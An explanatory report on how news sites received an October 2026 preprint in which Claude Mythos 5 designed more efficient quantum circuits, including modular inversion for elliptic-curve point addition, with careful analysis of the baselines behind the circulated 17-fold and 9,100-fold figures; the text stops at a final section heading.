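# How quantum computing and security commentators received Claude's quantum circuit designs of October 2026

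## What the preprint reported

Quantum computers use physical systems such as single atoms to do calculations that ordinary chips do badly or not at all. Existing machines are small and make many errors, so some researchers work on better hardware and others on programs that need less of it. *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, published in October 2026 by Gu, Kemeny and two colleagues, reports work on such programs. The researchers had Claude Mythos 5, a large language model made by Anthropic, design circuits for eight tasks that recur inside quantum algorithms. For seven of the tasks, the model found circuits that use fewer qubits and fewer resource-intensive gates than the best earlier ones. For the eighth, it found a new way to build a circuit for modular inversion, an arithmetic operation that matters for attacks on encryption.

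News sites and newsletters covered the result within days. Much of what they wrote depends on exactly what the researchers counted and why these circuits are hard to design.

### Qubits and gates

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A qubit can also be in a superposition, a combination of 0 and 1, and a group of qubits can be in a combination of many bit strings, each with a numerical weight. Because weights can be negative, two routes through a calculation that lead to the same outcome can cancel, which physicists call interference. Quantum algorithms get their speed from arranging the calculation so that the wrong answers cancel and the right ones reinforce each other.

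Gu and colleagues count logical qubits. Anthropic's own post about the work, *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026), puts today's machines at hundreds to thousands of qubits, but those are physical qubits. Each is a single unit of hardware, made from an atom, a superconducting circuit or a particle of light, and is easily corrupted by small disturbances. Error correction encodes one logical qubit in many physical qubits and repeatedly checks the group for errors while the program runs. The number of physical qubits needed for each logical one depends on the hardware and the error-correcting code, and is often in the hundreds. A machine able to run one of the circuits would therefore need far more physical qubits than the reported count suggests.

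*Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper from November, cites estimates that many of the most promising applications of quantum computing need thousands of logical qubits and between a billion and a million billion logical operations. On current projections, the first error-corrected processors will manage about a million operations. Closing that gap will take both better hardware and more efficient algorithms.

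At this level, a quantum program is a circuit, a fixed list of gates that each act on one or a few qubits. The Toffoli gate acts on three qubits, flipping the third if the first two are both 1 and leaving the first two unchanged. In symbols, it turns (a, b, t) into (a, b, t ⊕ ab), where ab is 1 only when a and b are both 1, and ⊕ is addition without a carry, so 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. If t starts at 0, it ends up holding "a and b", the output of an AND gate on an ordinary chip. IBM's *Simulating classical computations*, a lesson in its online course, shows that Toffoli gates and two simpler gates are enough to run any ordinary logic circuit on a quantum computer, with the number of gates growing roughly in proportion to the size of the original circuit.

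On an error-corrected machine, the Toffoli gate takes many more resources than the two simpler gates. With the usual codes, a machine can apply the simpler gates more or less directly to logical qubits, but each Toffoli gate uses up specially prepared quantum states, which take extra qubits and time to make. Researchers therefore measure work by counting Toffoli gates and mostly ignore the other gates.

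### No branching and no erasing

Gu and colleagues point to two constraints that ordinary programs escape.

An ordinary program can read a value and run only the branch that applies to it. A quantum register may hold a superposition of many values, and reading it would collapse the superposition to one of them. So the circuit has to contain the gates for every branch, with controls that make each branch take effect only on the inputs it applies to. Every branch adds to the gate count, even if it applies to hardly any inputs.

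One of the eight tasks, a decoder for Reed–Solomon codes, shows how this changes the choice of method. These error-correcting codes are used in QR codes, among other places. Antipov (2026) explained in *53 часа на задачу, над которой ученые бились годами*, written for the Russian security site SecurityLab, that the earlier circuit relied on the extended Euclidean algorithm, whose sequence of steps depends on the data. Claude chose the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, which repeats steps of the same kind a fixed number of times. Both are textbook methods, but Berlekamp–Massey fits better into a list of gates that the designer has to fix in advance.

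The other constraint is that a quantum circuit cannot simply wipe its scratch space, whereas an ordinary program overwrites values it no longer needs. Quantum gates are reversible, so the state before a gate can always be worked out from the state after it. Resetting a qubit to 0 regardless of its value would lose that information. The circuit has to undo the steps that filled the space, which is called uncomputation. *How to make quantum cheese* (2026), a paper on simulating porous materials, describes the standard pattern: evaluate a function, copy the result into an output qubit, then run the evaluation backwards.

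In a small example of the pattern, a circuit has three input qubits, a, b and c, and an output qubit r that should flip when all three inputs are 1. The Toffoli gate has only two controls, so the circuit needs a scratch qubit t, which starts at 0.

1. A Toffoli gate on a, b and t puts ab into t.
2. A Toffoli gate on t, c and r flips r if ab and c are both 1.
3. A second Toffoli gate on a, b and t turns t into ab ⊕ ab, which is 0.

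The answer is ready after step 2. Step 3 uses a resource-intensive gate to reset t to 0, which can matter later in the algorithm. Suppose b is 1, c is 0, and a is in an equal superposition of 0 and 1. The answer is 0 for both values of a, so r does not change. Suppose the algorithm then applies a Hadamard gate to a, which turns this particular superposition back into a definite 0. Writing a first and t second, the state after a proper clean-up is (|00⟩ + |10⟩)/√2. The Hadamard gate turns it into |00⟩ because the two routes that lead to a = 1 have opposite signs and cancel.

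Without step 3, the scratch qubit t still holds a copy of a, and the state is (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. The Hadamard gate turns this into (|00⟩ + |10⟩ + |01⟩ − |11⟩)/2. The two routes to a = 1 end with different values of t, so they no longer cancel, and measuring a gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The copy left in t prevents the interference even though nobody measured it. Physicists say that t is still entangled with the rest of the computation.

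In this case, step 3 can clear t without a Toffoli gate. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations*, a 2026 Google paper by Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, describes clearing a temporary AND with a measurement. The method measures t so that both outcomes are equally likely and reveal nothing about ab. One outcome leaves a wrong minus sign on the inputs where ab is 1, and a simple gate on a and b removes it.

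The same problem arises on a much larger scale in real circuits, where a long calculation produces many intermediate values. The designer can keep them all until the end, which takes more qubits, or clear them early and recompute them when needed, which takes more gates. If the task tolerates occasional failure, the designer can also leave out machinery that only rare inputs would use. Antipov reports that Claude's circuit for the Reed–Solomon decoder sets aside 19 qubits for exceptional intermediate values, where a design for the worst case would need hundreds. About one run in 10,000 needs more than 19 and fails, which the rules of the task allow.

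### Combined cost

Using fewer qubits can require more gates, and vice versa, so a search needs a single measure for comparing circuits. Gu and colleagues use the combined cost, which is the number of Toffoli gates multiplied by the peak number of logical qubits. Lower is better. The peak is the largest number of qubits in use at any one time, since a qubit that the circuit has cleared can be reused. The three-step example above has three Toffoli gates and five qubits, so its combined cost is 15. The measurement trick reduces it to 10.

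*Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？* (林, 2026), an explainer on a Taiwanese news portal, cites one realistically sized example from the team's published results. The circuit adds two points on an elliptic curve over 256-bit numbers, using 4,006,673 Toffoli gates and a peak of 935 logical qubits, clean-up included. Multiplying the two counts gives about 3.75 billion, a combined measure of the resources it needs.

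Measures of this kind are common in the field. Shirobokov and colleagues use nearly the same one, but count another resource-intensive gate, the T gate, instead of the Toffoli. But using the product involves a judgement that halving the qubits is worth exactly as much as halving the gates. A laboratory with a small, fast machine would value the two differently from one with a large, slow machine. According to 林, the researchers accept this and write that the right score depends on the hardware and the application.

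### How the search worked

For each task, the team wrote a plain-language specification of what the circuit had to compute. Claude Mythos 5 then wrote Python code to build the circuit. A separate program, the evaluator, checked whether the circuit worked, counted its gates and qubits, and returned the errors and the score. The model used these to write the next version.

The search framework, which Gu and colleagues call evolutionary, develops several lines of design in parallel over many rounds and keeps the promising ones as material for later attempts. Unlike the random variation in biological evolution, the changes come from the language model, which can read the error report and reason about what to change. People wrote the starting instructions and occasionally asked the model to search more widely.

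Earlier optimisation software took an existing circuit and applied rewriting rules, each guaranteed to preserve what the circuit does. The result was correct but stayed close to the starting point. Khattar and colleagues likewise complain that such tools tidy small stretches of a circuit and leave the underlying algorithm unchanged. An evaluator that checks a circuit's behaviour lets the model discard the old algorithm altogether, as it did with the Reed–Solomon decoder, provided the replacement works.

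This depends on having an evaluator that runs on an ordinary computer, and no such program exists for quantum circuits in general. Khattar and colleagues put the limit for checking an arbitrary circuit at roughly 40 qubits. The eight tasks avoid this limit because they consist of ordinary arithmetic and logic in reversible form. When the input is a definite string of bits, such a circuit never enters a superposition, so a classical program can follow it gate by gate, tracking one string of bits and a sign.

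### The eight tasks

The tasks come from numerical computation, chemistry, optimisation, quantum simulation and number theory. Each is an ordinary calculation within a larger quantum algorithm. Gu and colleagues chose such calculations because, for many practical problems, a small set of them uses most of the computing resources.

In simulation the pieces are often numerical functions. The repulsion energy between two electrons depends on one divided by their distance. The square of the distance is easier to calculate from their coordinates, so a circuit that simulates them has to compute an inverse square root for every pair. Chemistry algorithms can also need large tables of precomputed numbers. A component called quantum read-only memory loads these into qubits, and it too has to work on a superposition, looking up many entries at once.

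The optimisation work involves decoders because of an algorithm called decoded quantum interferometry, which turns the search for a good solution into the problem of correcting errors in a coded message. The algorithm needs a decoder that can run on a superposition of messages, and the Reed–Solomon task comes from this requirement. Another task was a decoder for Hermitian codes, a more elaborate family built from algebraic curves. Křelina, in *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody, rekordní opravy kvantových chyb, korekce v reálném čase*, a news round-up for the Czech site Lupa.cz, singles out the Hermitian decoder as one of the most striking results.

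In seven of the eight tasks, Claude's circuit used both fewer Toffoli gates and fewer qubits than the earlier circuit used as the baseline. This is a stronger result than a lower product of the two counts, because a designer can lower the product by cutting one count sharply and raising the other slightly. In Křelina's summary, the product fell by a factor of about four to several thousand, depending on the task.

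Modular inversion, the eighth task, belongs to number theory. It is division in a number system that wraps round at a fixed limit, as the hours do on a clock. 林 gives the example that in a system that wraps at 7, 5 is the inverse of 3, because 3 times 5 is 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. With 256-bit numbers the operation requires a lot of computing resources, and it accounts for most of those used in point addition, the step that a quantum attack on elliptic-curve cryptography repeats many times. The new circuits use divsteps, a classical method that Bernstein and Yang published in 2019. It had been impractical in reversible form because a circuit would have had to record the choice made at every step.

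Here the researchers claim a better trade-off between Toffoli gates and qubits rather than a saving in both. The best known designs form a frontier along which a designer can reduce one count only by raising the other, and the divsteps circuits improve on that frontier. Some versions save gates and others save qubits, so no single earlier circuit is the obvious comparison.

### Authors, dates and the kind of result

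Andi Gu, a physicist at Harvard, led the project as a member of Anthropic's STEM Fellows Program. Alek Kemeny, a quantum physicist at Anthropic, mentored him. The other two authors are Susanne Yelin and Mikhail Lukin, both of Harvard. Lukin also lists an affiliation with QuEra Computing, a Boston company that builds quantum computers out of atoms. This is why some news reports name QuEra as a third institution in the work.

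The preprint became public on 15 October 2026, and Anthropic published the first popular account of the results in a post on 16 October. Anthropic makes Claude, employs one of the preprint's authors, and ran the programme that another took part in.

The team produced a set of circuit designs with their resource counts. Nobody has run the circuits on quantum hardware, and no existing machine could run the larger ones. The counts leave out much of what a physical machine would require, such as the overhead of error correction, the scheduling of operations and the connections between qubits. The researchers released their code, including the task rules, the circuits and the evaluator, and 林 notes that an ordinary computer is enough to start examining and simulating the circuits.

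## Who responded and what they emphasised

At least six outlets wrote about the circuits, most within about a week, and they emphasised different things. A Russian security site put the breaking of cryptography in its headline, a quantum industry trade site put a very large multiplier in its own, and a Taiwanese explainer was mostly about scratch space. Anthropic's announcement had mentioned the arrival of practical quantum computers. Nearly all the outlets' information came from the research team and Anthropic.

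### From the preprint to the announcement

The preprint's abstract is restrained. Gu and colleagues wrote that the new circuits "significantly reduce" both gates and qubits in seven tasks, and that the eighth result "substantially" improves the trade-off between the two. The abstract gives no multipliers and no forecast of when useful quantum computers will exist. It also does not mention encryption, although the eighth task matters for attacks on it. It ends with the prospect of language models helping to "co-design" new algorithms.

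Anthropic's post came out a day later and was written for a wider public, with qubits explained near the start. In the opening summary, the company made three claims that are not in the paper's abstract: that Claude had worked "largely on its own", that some of its designs improved on the best published ones by an order of magnitude or more, and that practical quantum computers "could arrive sooner than previously anticipated".

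The remark about timing is an inference. A useful program needs a certain number of logical qubits and gates. If better circuits lower that number, a smaller machine will do, and engineers can presumably build one sooner. The inference is weakest in moving from a single circuit to a whole program. This step is plausible because Gu and colleagues say that a few subroutines use most of the resources in many practical problems. But a tenfold reduction in a subroutine's resources gives a tenfold reduction for the program only if the subroutine used nearly all of them to begin with. Anthropic's summary also gives no date for either the old expectation or the new one, so the forecast would be hard to check against later events.

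### The first articles, 17 to 19 October

On 17 October, the technology site WWWhat's New examined a claimed 17-fold improvement. It reported finding no independent expert assessments and warned readers that the figures came from the people who made the circuits. The preprint had been public for only two days, so the lack of assessments is weak evidence about what experts thought.

The next day, the Taiwanese portal yam News carried 林's explainer, written for the news service 媒角抵加News. The portal has a general readership, but 林 also wrote for researchers and teachers in Taiwan who might want to try the code. The headline is a question about how the circuits save on "scratch paper". The article compares a quantum circuit to someone who has finished a sum and must also put away the working according to fixed rules.

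林 states the main reservation in the first paragraph, describing the result as circuit design and resource estimation that nobody has yet tested on quantum hardware. 林 repeats this caution when giving the counts for the 935-qubit point-addition circuit.

林 had also opened the files released with the preprint, and reported several details missing from both the abstract and Anthropic's summary. A point-addition circuit passes the evaluator if it fails on no more than 20 of 100,000 sampled inputs. The "OK" in the results file comes from the authors' own tool. The researchers call the evaluator "independent" because it is separate from the model that proposes the circuits, not because outsiders did the checking.

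The article gives no multiplier for the improvement. For point addition, 林 notes that the team's task file sets no single baseline, so any one number would depend on which earlier circuit a writer picked for comparison.

林 also credited the older mathematics. The story had a local angle because Bo-Yin Yang, who co-authored divsteps, works at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy.

Antipov's article for SecurityLab appeared early on 19 October, with a link to a Spanish version. The headline is aimed at the site's readers, who work in computer security or follow it closely. Its first half contrasts the model's 53 hours with the years that scientists had supposedly struggled with the same problem. The second half reads, in English, "Claude Mythos cut the cost of breaking cryptography 17-fold".

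The headline makes a much broader claim than Antipov's text. In the text, the factor of 17 refers to the number of gates in one version of the new circuit, which also needs 12% more qubits than the most compact earlier design. Antipov writes that point addition is part of quantum algorithms for a problem that some modern cryptography depends on. He does not say which scientists had spent years on the task. Much of the article is about how Claude arrived at its designs, and near the end he points out that better circuits do not solve the hardware problems. Qubits still lose their state easily, and a practical machine will need error correction, fast decoders and complicated control electronics.

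Antipov names neither the researchers nor Harvard, and Anthropic appears only in a tag and behind a link. Readers who don't follow the link won't learn from the article that the company that makes Claude also took part in the study. This is a serious omission, because the article opens by stating that Claude redesigned the circuits by itself. Antipov ends by saying that a language model can check its own solutions, which fits poorly with his earlier description of a separate program that did the checking. He has some grounds for the claim, since by his account Claude also ran simulations and wrote out a formal proof.

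### The trade press and the digests

Quantum Computing Report, a news site for people in the quantum industry, ran the story under a headline about Harvard, Anthropic and QuEra using language models to find circuits with "up to 9,100x" lower resource requirements. The headline gives only the largest reduction. Křelina, whose Czech digest links to the article, puts the reductions at between about four times and more than 9,100 times, depending on the task.

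The headline also presents QuEra as a full partner, although the preprint lists it only among Lukin's affiliations. Readers might easily confuse the circuits with a separate project, which another trade site, The Quantum Insider, had covered earlier. *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process* describes software that Claude developed to restart a quantum computer's laser system after a fault. According to QuEra, the software restored the system in 695 of 700 timed trials, across seven types of fault, and never falsely reported a recovery. QuEra could count successes and failures on working equipment, which nobody can yet do for the larger circuits in the preprint.

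Křelina's digest appears regularly on Lupa.cz, a site about the Czech internet, which publishes it with the blog Qubits.cz. This edition includes news from 21 October, so it came out that day or later. The circuits come first in the headline but third in the text, where they get one paragraph.

Křelina devotes much of that paragraph to method, writing that the savings came from new algorithmic structures rather than from tidying up individual gates. His examples include replacing conditional arithmetic with SWAP operations, which exchange the contents of two qubits and so move data to where the circuit needs it, and reconstructing intermediate results without storing the whole history of the calculation. He also notes that the number of qubits for the Hermitian decoder fell from about 190,000 to under 2,400, roughly an 80-fold reduction before counting any saving in gates. He concludes that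 some future progress may come from automated searches for new constructions as well as from more powerful hardware.

Křelina expresses no reservations, and he applies the range of four to 9,100 to all eight tasks. This is a slight overstatement, since the eighth task has no agreed baseline. The rest of the digest is much the same. In an item on Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers, he reports the company's error-correction record and its favourable comparison with rival machines without comment. The missing caveats probably reflect the format more than any particular enthusiasm for Claude.

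The Quantum Space's *October 2026 Quantum Intelligence Brief* (2026), a monthly review for business readers, emphasised other topics. Published on 6 November, it opens with error correction, processor performance, links between quantum and ordinary computers, and a trial in energy forecasting. Its tags include Google, Quantinuum and IonQ, but not Anthropic or QuEra.

One item in the brief is closely related to the circuits. On 15 October, the day the preprint became public, Google reported a new way of making magic states, which Toffoli gates use up, on its Willow processor. The method, called cultivation, reduced errors about fortyfold compared with untreated states and reached a fidelity of 99.99%, or an error of about one in 10,000. The Quantum Space treated this as progress on one component and cautioned that a complete practical machine did not yet exist.

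The point-addition circuit that 林 describes has about four million Toffoli gates. If each gate used just one magic state with a one in 10,000 chance of being faulty, a single run would contain around 400 faulty states, and an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography repeats the operation many times. Claude's designs reduce the number of magic states a program needs, but hardware teams still have to make each state far more reliable, and when practical machines arrive depends partly on that work.

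The Quantum Space recommends that business readers ask which technical barrier a result has lowered, what remains to be demonstrated and how the improvement might affect a real workload. 林, Antipov and Křelina answer the first question in their articles, and 林 and Antipov partly answer the second. None of the three estimates what the new circuits would do for a complete job a customer might want to run. An article in Eurasia Review discussed AI advancing faster than quantum hardware.

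### What the writers worked from

林, Antipov and Křelina all worked from documents. None of them quotes an outside expert, and they do not quote the four researchers either.

林 cited the widest range of sources, including the preprint, Anthropic's post, a fixed version of the public code, Bernstein and Yang's original paper and a page from Taiwan's science council. 林 labels Anthropic's post as an explanation from an organisation that took part in the research. Antipov links to the preprint and the same post, but calls the post a "description of the experiment", which makes it sound neutral. Křelina's paragraph links only to Quantum Computing Report, so a reader who wants to check a number has to go through another news article first.

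The treatment of the formal proof shows the value of opening the files most clearly. Claude's circuit for modular inversion determines from the current values which steps it took earlier, and part of the argument for this method is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof line by line. Antipov reported that Claude had formalised its proof in Lean. 林 also reported that, according to the accompanying notes, the proof does not cover the complete quantum circuit or its gate and qubit counts. The two accounts are compatible, but someone who read only Antipov's could easily assume that a computer had verified the entire design.

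The writers relied most heavily on Anthropic for how the search went. Both 林 and Antipov took the 53-hour figure from the company's post, along with its account of how little people had intervened. 林 attributes the figure to the company in the same sentence. Antipov attributes it in the body of his article but also opens his headline with it, unattributed. Anyone with the right skills can rerun the public evaluator and confirm a gate count, but the result would not show how long Claude searched or how much help it had.

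Each writer's emphasis seems to have depended more on their readership than on any disagreement about the findings. The clearest example is encryption, which is in the headline that Antipov's security readers saw. 林 mentions only that modular inversion occurs in calculations on elliptic curves, and Křelina leaves the subject out. The two prominent multipliers follow a similar pattern. The 17 comes from the task connected to encryption, while the 9,100 is the top of a range across very different tasks, which suits a trade headline about the method's power.

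The articles broadly agree, but this adds little support for the results because the writers were all describing the same preprint and the material around it. An outside specialist could have told them how much effort had gone into the earlier circuits, which can't be determined from the team's gate counts. Some of those circuits may have been the product of years of competition between skilled designers, while others may have been first attempts that nobody had tried very hard to improve. A large reduction would be much more impressive in the first case than in the second.

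## What "17 times" and "9,100 times" measure

An improvement factor is the old count divided by the new one, so it depends on which earlier circuit is used for comparison and on what is counted. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open competition, launched in May 2026, to design circuits for point addition, the operation behind the "17 times" headline. The organisers ranked entries by the same combined cost that the preprint uses. By late July, the best entry had a combined cost 7.2 times lower than that of the competition's starting circuit, but it was only about twice as good as a circuit that Google had reported.

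### The baseline for "17 times"

The 17-fold figure fits the point-addition circuit that 林 described, which uses about four million Toffoli gates and 935 logical qubits. The baseline comes from *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026), in which Luo, Yang and colleagues set out to use as few qubits as possible.

Modular inversion takes up most of the space in point addition. Luo's team does this step with the extended Euclidean algorithm, which repeatedly replaces a pair of numbers with smaller ones while a second pair grows, so the two pairs can share the same qubits. But the boundary between them moves at different rates for different inputs, so the circuit needs gates for every position the boundary might have reached. The design also saves space by using a measurement, followed by a correction, to clear a number the calculation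 no longer needs.

For n-bit numbers, the design needs 3n + 6⌊log₂ n⌋ + 19 qubits, which is 835 when n = 256. It uses about 1,051n² Toffoli gates, or 68.9 million, plus smaller terms that the formula leaves out. The circulated comparison used slightly higher values, 838 qubits and about 70 million gates. Claude's circuit has 17.5 times fewer gates by the circulated figures and 17.2 times fewer by the formula. In both cases, it has 12% more qubits.

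The "17 times" figure is therefore correct for the reduction in gates against one baseline. The search was trying to lower a combined measure of gates and qubits, which fell slightly less because of the extra qubits, from about 58 billion to 3.75 billion, a factor of between 15 and 16. In the headline, Antipov treated the gate count as the whole measure.

The baseline was also weakest in gate count, where Claude's circuit gained most. Luo and colleagues say they gave priority to qubits, and they list the gate count as an open problem because several parts of their circuit might allow substantial savings. They also suggest automated, AI-assisted searches for better circuits. A gate reduction was probably easier to find here than in a design that already had few gates.

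Another difference is that Luo's circuit is exact, whereas the rules for Claude's allow it to fail on up to 20 of 100,000 sampled inputs. 林 reports that Claude's circuit runs 533 rounds of its main loop, while the team's formal proof shows that 590 are enough for the worst case. Stopping early saves about a tenth of the rounds, so the allowance for failures seems to explain only a small part of the 17-fold saving.

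### A different baseline

In June 2026, Schrottenloher published a point-addition circuit that needs far fewer gates than Luo's. It runs a version of Euclid's algorithm, records each decision in a compact transcript, and replays the transcript to do the division. The tradeoff is that storing the transcript takes qubits. The version with the fewest gates uses 1,446 qubits and about 1.86 million Toffoli gates.

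Claude's circuit has 35% fewer qubits than this baseline but more than twice as many gates. Its combined score, which guided Claude's search, is 39% higher (lower is better), or 36% higher if one rounds Schrottenloher's gate count to 1.9 million. On the same score, the circuit is about 16 times better than another recent design.

The table below adds several entries from the competition. Combined costs are in billions.

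| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition entry, fewest qubits in July | 825 | 489 million | 404 |
| Luo and colleagues | 835 | 69 million | 58 |
| Claude, one of several variants | 935 | 4.0 million | 3.75 |
| Competition entry | 948 | 54.8 million | 51.9 |
| Competition entry | 980 | 28.8 million | 28.3 |
| Competition entry, best score in July | 1,151 | 1.30 million | 1.50 |
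| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.39 million | 2.85 |
| Competition entry, after July | 1,321 | 0.95 million | 1.26 |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.86 million | 2.69 |

Compared with the 825-qubit entry, Claude's circuit has 122 times fewer gates but 13% more qubits. A writer who wanted a bigger number than 17 could have used that 122, but 林 had good reason to give no single factor for this task.

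### Extending the trade-off frontier

No other circuit in the table has both fewer qubits and fewer gates than Claude's, so Claude's is on the trade-off frontier. The 948-qubit and 980-qubit circuits are no longer on it, because they use more qubits than Claude's and about 14 and 7 times as many gates, respectively.

Before the preprint appeared, Long and colleagues had noticed that this part of the frontier had few entries. The entries with the fewest qubits shared them as Luo's does, and needed tens or hundreds of millions of gates. The entries with low gate counts used a recorded transcript and needed more than 1,100 qubits. The competition paper suggested that the gap might come from the two architectures available rather than from any basic limit, and that "a hybrid or otherwise undiscovered construction" might close it. Claude's divsteps circuit closes much of the gap by recovering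 many of its earlier choices from the current values rather than storing them all.

The value of Claude's circuit depends on the size of the machine. A machine with 1,000 logical qubits available for point addition could not run either of Schrottenloher's circuits or the competition's best-scoring ones. Of the circuits in the table that it could run, Claude's has by far the fewest gates. A machine with 1,200 qubits could run the July winner, which does a similar job with about a third as many gates as Claude's.

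That winner's combined score is 2.5 times lower than Claude's, which makes it a more serious rival on that measure than Schrottenloher's circuit. The score of the entry from after July is about three times lower than Claude's. Both were public before the preprint, so anyone who calls the 935-qubit circuit the best available for point addition would have to explain why these two don't count.

These figures should be discounted somewhat, because the competition lets one of the two points be ordinary data, fixed in advance, while an efficient version of the full attack selects that point in superposition. Long's team adapted the July winner to do this, which raised it to 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates. Multiplying qubits by gates gives about 1.96 billion, still only around half of Claude's total.

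Reliability is a bigger problem for the comparison. In a test on 100,000 random inputs, the adapted circuit gave wrong results on 0.191%, nearly ten times the failure rate that Gu's evaluator allows, so it would not have passed the preprint's test. Making it more reliable would presumably take more gates. Long's team also counts the average number of gates that run, which can be lower than the number written into the circuit. For reasons like these, the competition paper treats its comparisons with other designs as context and does not claim outright superiority.

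The comparison could also change in Claude's favour, because the 935-qubit circuit is only one of the new designs and another might use fewer resources overall.

### Why multiply qubits by gates?

An error-corrected machine has to protect its logical qubits for as long as a program runs. Toffoli gates take up much of that time, or much of the equipment that prepares the special states they use. Multiplying the number of logical qubits by the number of Toffoli gates therefore gives a rough measure of how much of the machine a program occupies and for how long. Long's team calls this product an approximation to "spacetime volume".

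Ranking by the product also discourages designs that reduce one count by greatly increasing the other. The competition's 825-qubit entry uses ten fewer qubits than Luo's circuit but about seven times as many gates. It would rank ahead of Luo's circuit on qubits alone, but its product is about seven times higher. The competition kept a separate track for low-qubit designs, since someone with a very small machine might still want them.

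One weakness is that the score ignores how many gates can run at the same time, so two circuits with equal counts get equal scores even if one can finish much sooner. It also uses the peak number of qubits, so a circuit that needs 935 qubits only for a moment scores the same as one that needs them throughout.

The point-addition circuits support the warning from Gu and colleagues that the right score depends on the hardware and the application. If qubits are especially scarce, one might square the qubit count before multiplying. Claude's circuit then scores about 10% lower than Schrottenloher's low-gate version, which reverses their order, while the July winner stays ahead of both. Someone with a fixed number of qubits would choose the circuit with the fewest gates among those that fit, rather than use a product.

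### The 9,100-fold figure

The 9,100-fold reduction almost certainly comes from the decoder for Hermitian codes. By Křelina's figures, its qubit count fell about 80-fold from around 190,000. For the product of the qubit and Toffoli gate counts to fall 9,100-fold, the Toffoli count must have fallen about 115-fold. The 9,100 figure therefore doesn't mean that the decoder would fit on a machine thousands of times smaller.

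Who built the 190,000-qubit baseline matters a good deal, but the public descriptions don't make it clear. Křelina refers to "known reference designs", Anthropic to "the best published circuits", and the preprint's abstract to "the state of the art". Any of these phrases could describe a detailed published circuit, a rough published estimate, or a circuit the team assembled from a published classical method because nobody had designed a detailed quantum version.

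The size of the reduction suggests that the baseline had not been optimised much. Several groups of specialists have competed to improve circuits for point addition, and in nine years they cut the qubit count less than threefold. By the formulas collected in Luo's paper, a 2017 design needed more than 2,300 logical qubits for 256-bit numbers, and Luo's own needs 835. One search would be unlikely to remove nearly 99% of the qubits from a decoder that had received similar attention.

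If the team built the baseline itself, the 9,100 measures the improvement from a straightforward translation to an optimised circuit. That optimisation is still useful, because someone has to do it before the decoder can run, and a model that does it automatically saves expert labour. But a specialist given a few weeks might have found much of the same saving, so the factor would be weak evidence that Claude can outdo specialists. If the baseline was a published circuit, the result would be an advance on the literature.

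The new decoder's counts are safer to quote than the factor. A design with fewer than 2,400 logical qubits is small enough to be interesting even if its predecessor was wasteful. Researchers can also compare the counts with those of any later decoder for the same task without first agreeing on a fair baseline.

### Factors of 12, 32 and 39

Three smaller factors also circulated, and they are hard to compare with each other or with the two headline figures.

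According to Antipov, the factor of 12 for the Reed–Solomon decoder is the reduction in gates in the most resource-intensive part of the circuit. The saving for the whole decoder depends on that part's original share of the gates. If it had accounted for 90% of them and the rest of the circuit stayed the same, the total would have fallen by a factor of 5.7. The factor of 12 also leaves out the saving in qubits, so the decoder's combined use of gates and qubits may have fallen by either more or less than 12-fold.

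The factor of 32 is for an angle rotation in the Harrow-Hassidim-Lloyd (HHL) algorithm, a quantum method for solving systems of linear equations. The rotation turns a qubit through an angle that depends on the reciprocal of a number held in other qubits. The factor of 39 is for the Gaussian function, or bell curve.

Both of these tasks involve calculating a function to a limited precision, so the baseline also depends on the precision chosen. More accurate answers need longer numbers and more arithmetic. A circuit built for twelve correct digits will look wasteful beside one built for six, even if it is well designed. For the factor to be fair, both circuits therefore have to meet the same accuracy requirement over the same range of inputs. 林 recommends that researchers who examine the team's tasks check the precision and failure conditions as well as the inputs and answers.

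These numbers are a poor basis for ranking Claude's achievements. Researchers have published detailed quantum circuits for elliptic curves since 2003, and several groups improved them in 2026 alone. The 17-fold gate reduction for point addition, which used a few more qubits, may well have been harder to find than the 39-fold reduction for the Gaussian function, a less contested task. It may also have been harder to find than the 9,100-fold improvement, if the baseline for that figure was as unrefined as it appears.

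### Seven tasks or eight?

WWWhat's New reported that Anthropic's post claims an improvement in all eight tasks, while the preprint is usually cited for improvements in seven. The two counts use different definitions of improvement.

There are seven improvements if each must save both qubits and gates, and eight if a better trade-off between the two also counts, as with modular inversion. The comparison with other point-addition circuits supports the count of eight.

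Anthropic's wording is defensible on the second definition, but it obscures an important difference in the most publicised task. A reader told that Claude improved on the best earlier circuits in every task would reasonably expect the new point-addition circuit to have lower combined resource use than Schrottenloher's, but the 935-qubit version does not. The abstract is clearer because it specifies which counts fell in the seven tasks and describes the eighth result separately.

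## How much of the work was Claude's own

Antipov and 林 both repeated Anthropic's account that Claude designed the circuits with very little human help. That could mean that nobody intervened during the search, that Claude chose the method, or that the method was new. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a program that tries random settings overnight needs no supervision but doesn't invent anything, and a student can pick the right textbook method for a hard problem without discovering a new one.

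### What people supplied

The researchers chose the eight problems, specified each one, wrote the evaluator and decided on the score. A different score would probably have led to different circuits. The team also decided how often a circuit may fail, and some of the savings depend on allowing those failures. According to 林, the public files include reference functions that compute the correct answers, so each task had a precise target.

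Antipov writes that nobody intervened in the ordinary rounds of a search once it had started, but the researchers sometimes asked Claude to consider a wider range of solutions. They presumably did so because Claude, as Anthropic remarked, leaned towards familiar approaches. Such a request contains no mathematics, but it conveys an expert's judgement that the current line of work is unlikely to yield more. Supervisors often help doctoral students in much the same way. Without these requests, Claude might have kept refining a known design. Neither Antipov nor 林 reports when the requests were made or how the search went without them, so it is hard to tell how much they mattered.

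The 53-hour run on point addition is the best-documented case. According to Antipov, Claude's first rules for the key step worked only on small examples. It then turned to mathematical analysis, derived new algebraic relations and used them to obtain a general formula. After testing the formula numerically, it wrote a proof in Lean. A program that only varied its code and kept whatever scored well would have been unlikely to switch from failed rules to algebra.

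The 53 hours are elapsed time. The framework develops several designs in parallel, so the total computing time could be much longer. 林 notes that repeating the full search would take model calls and computing resources, but gives no cost.

People plausibly did little during the run, but the only evidence for this comes from Anthropic and the research team. One run also isn't enough to tell how often the same set-up would succeed.

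### Why inversion takes most of the gates

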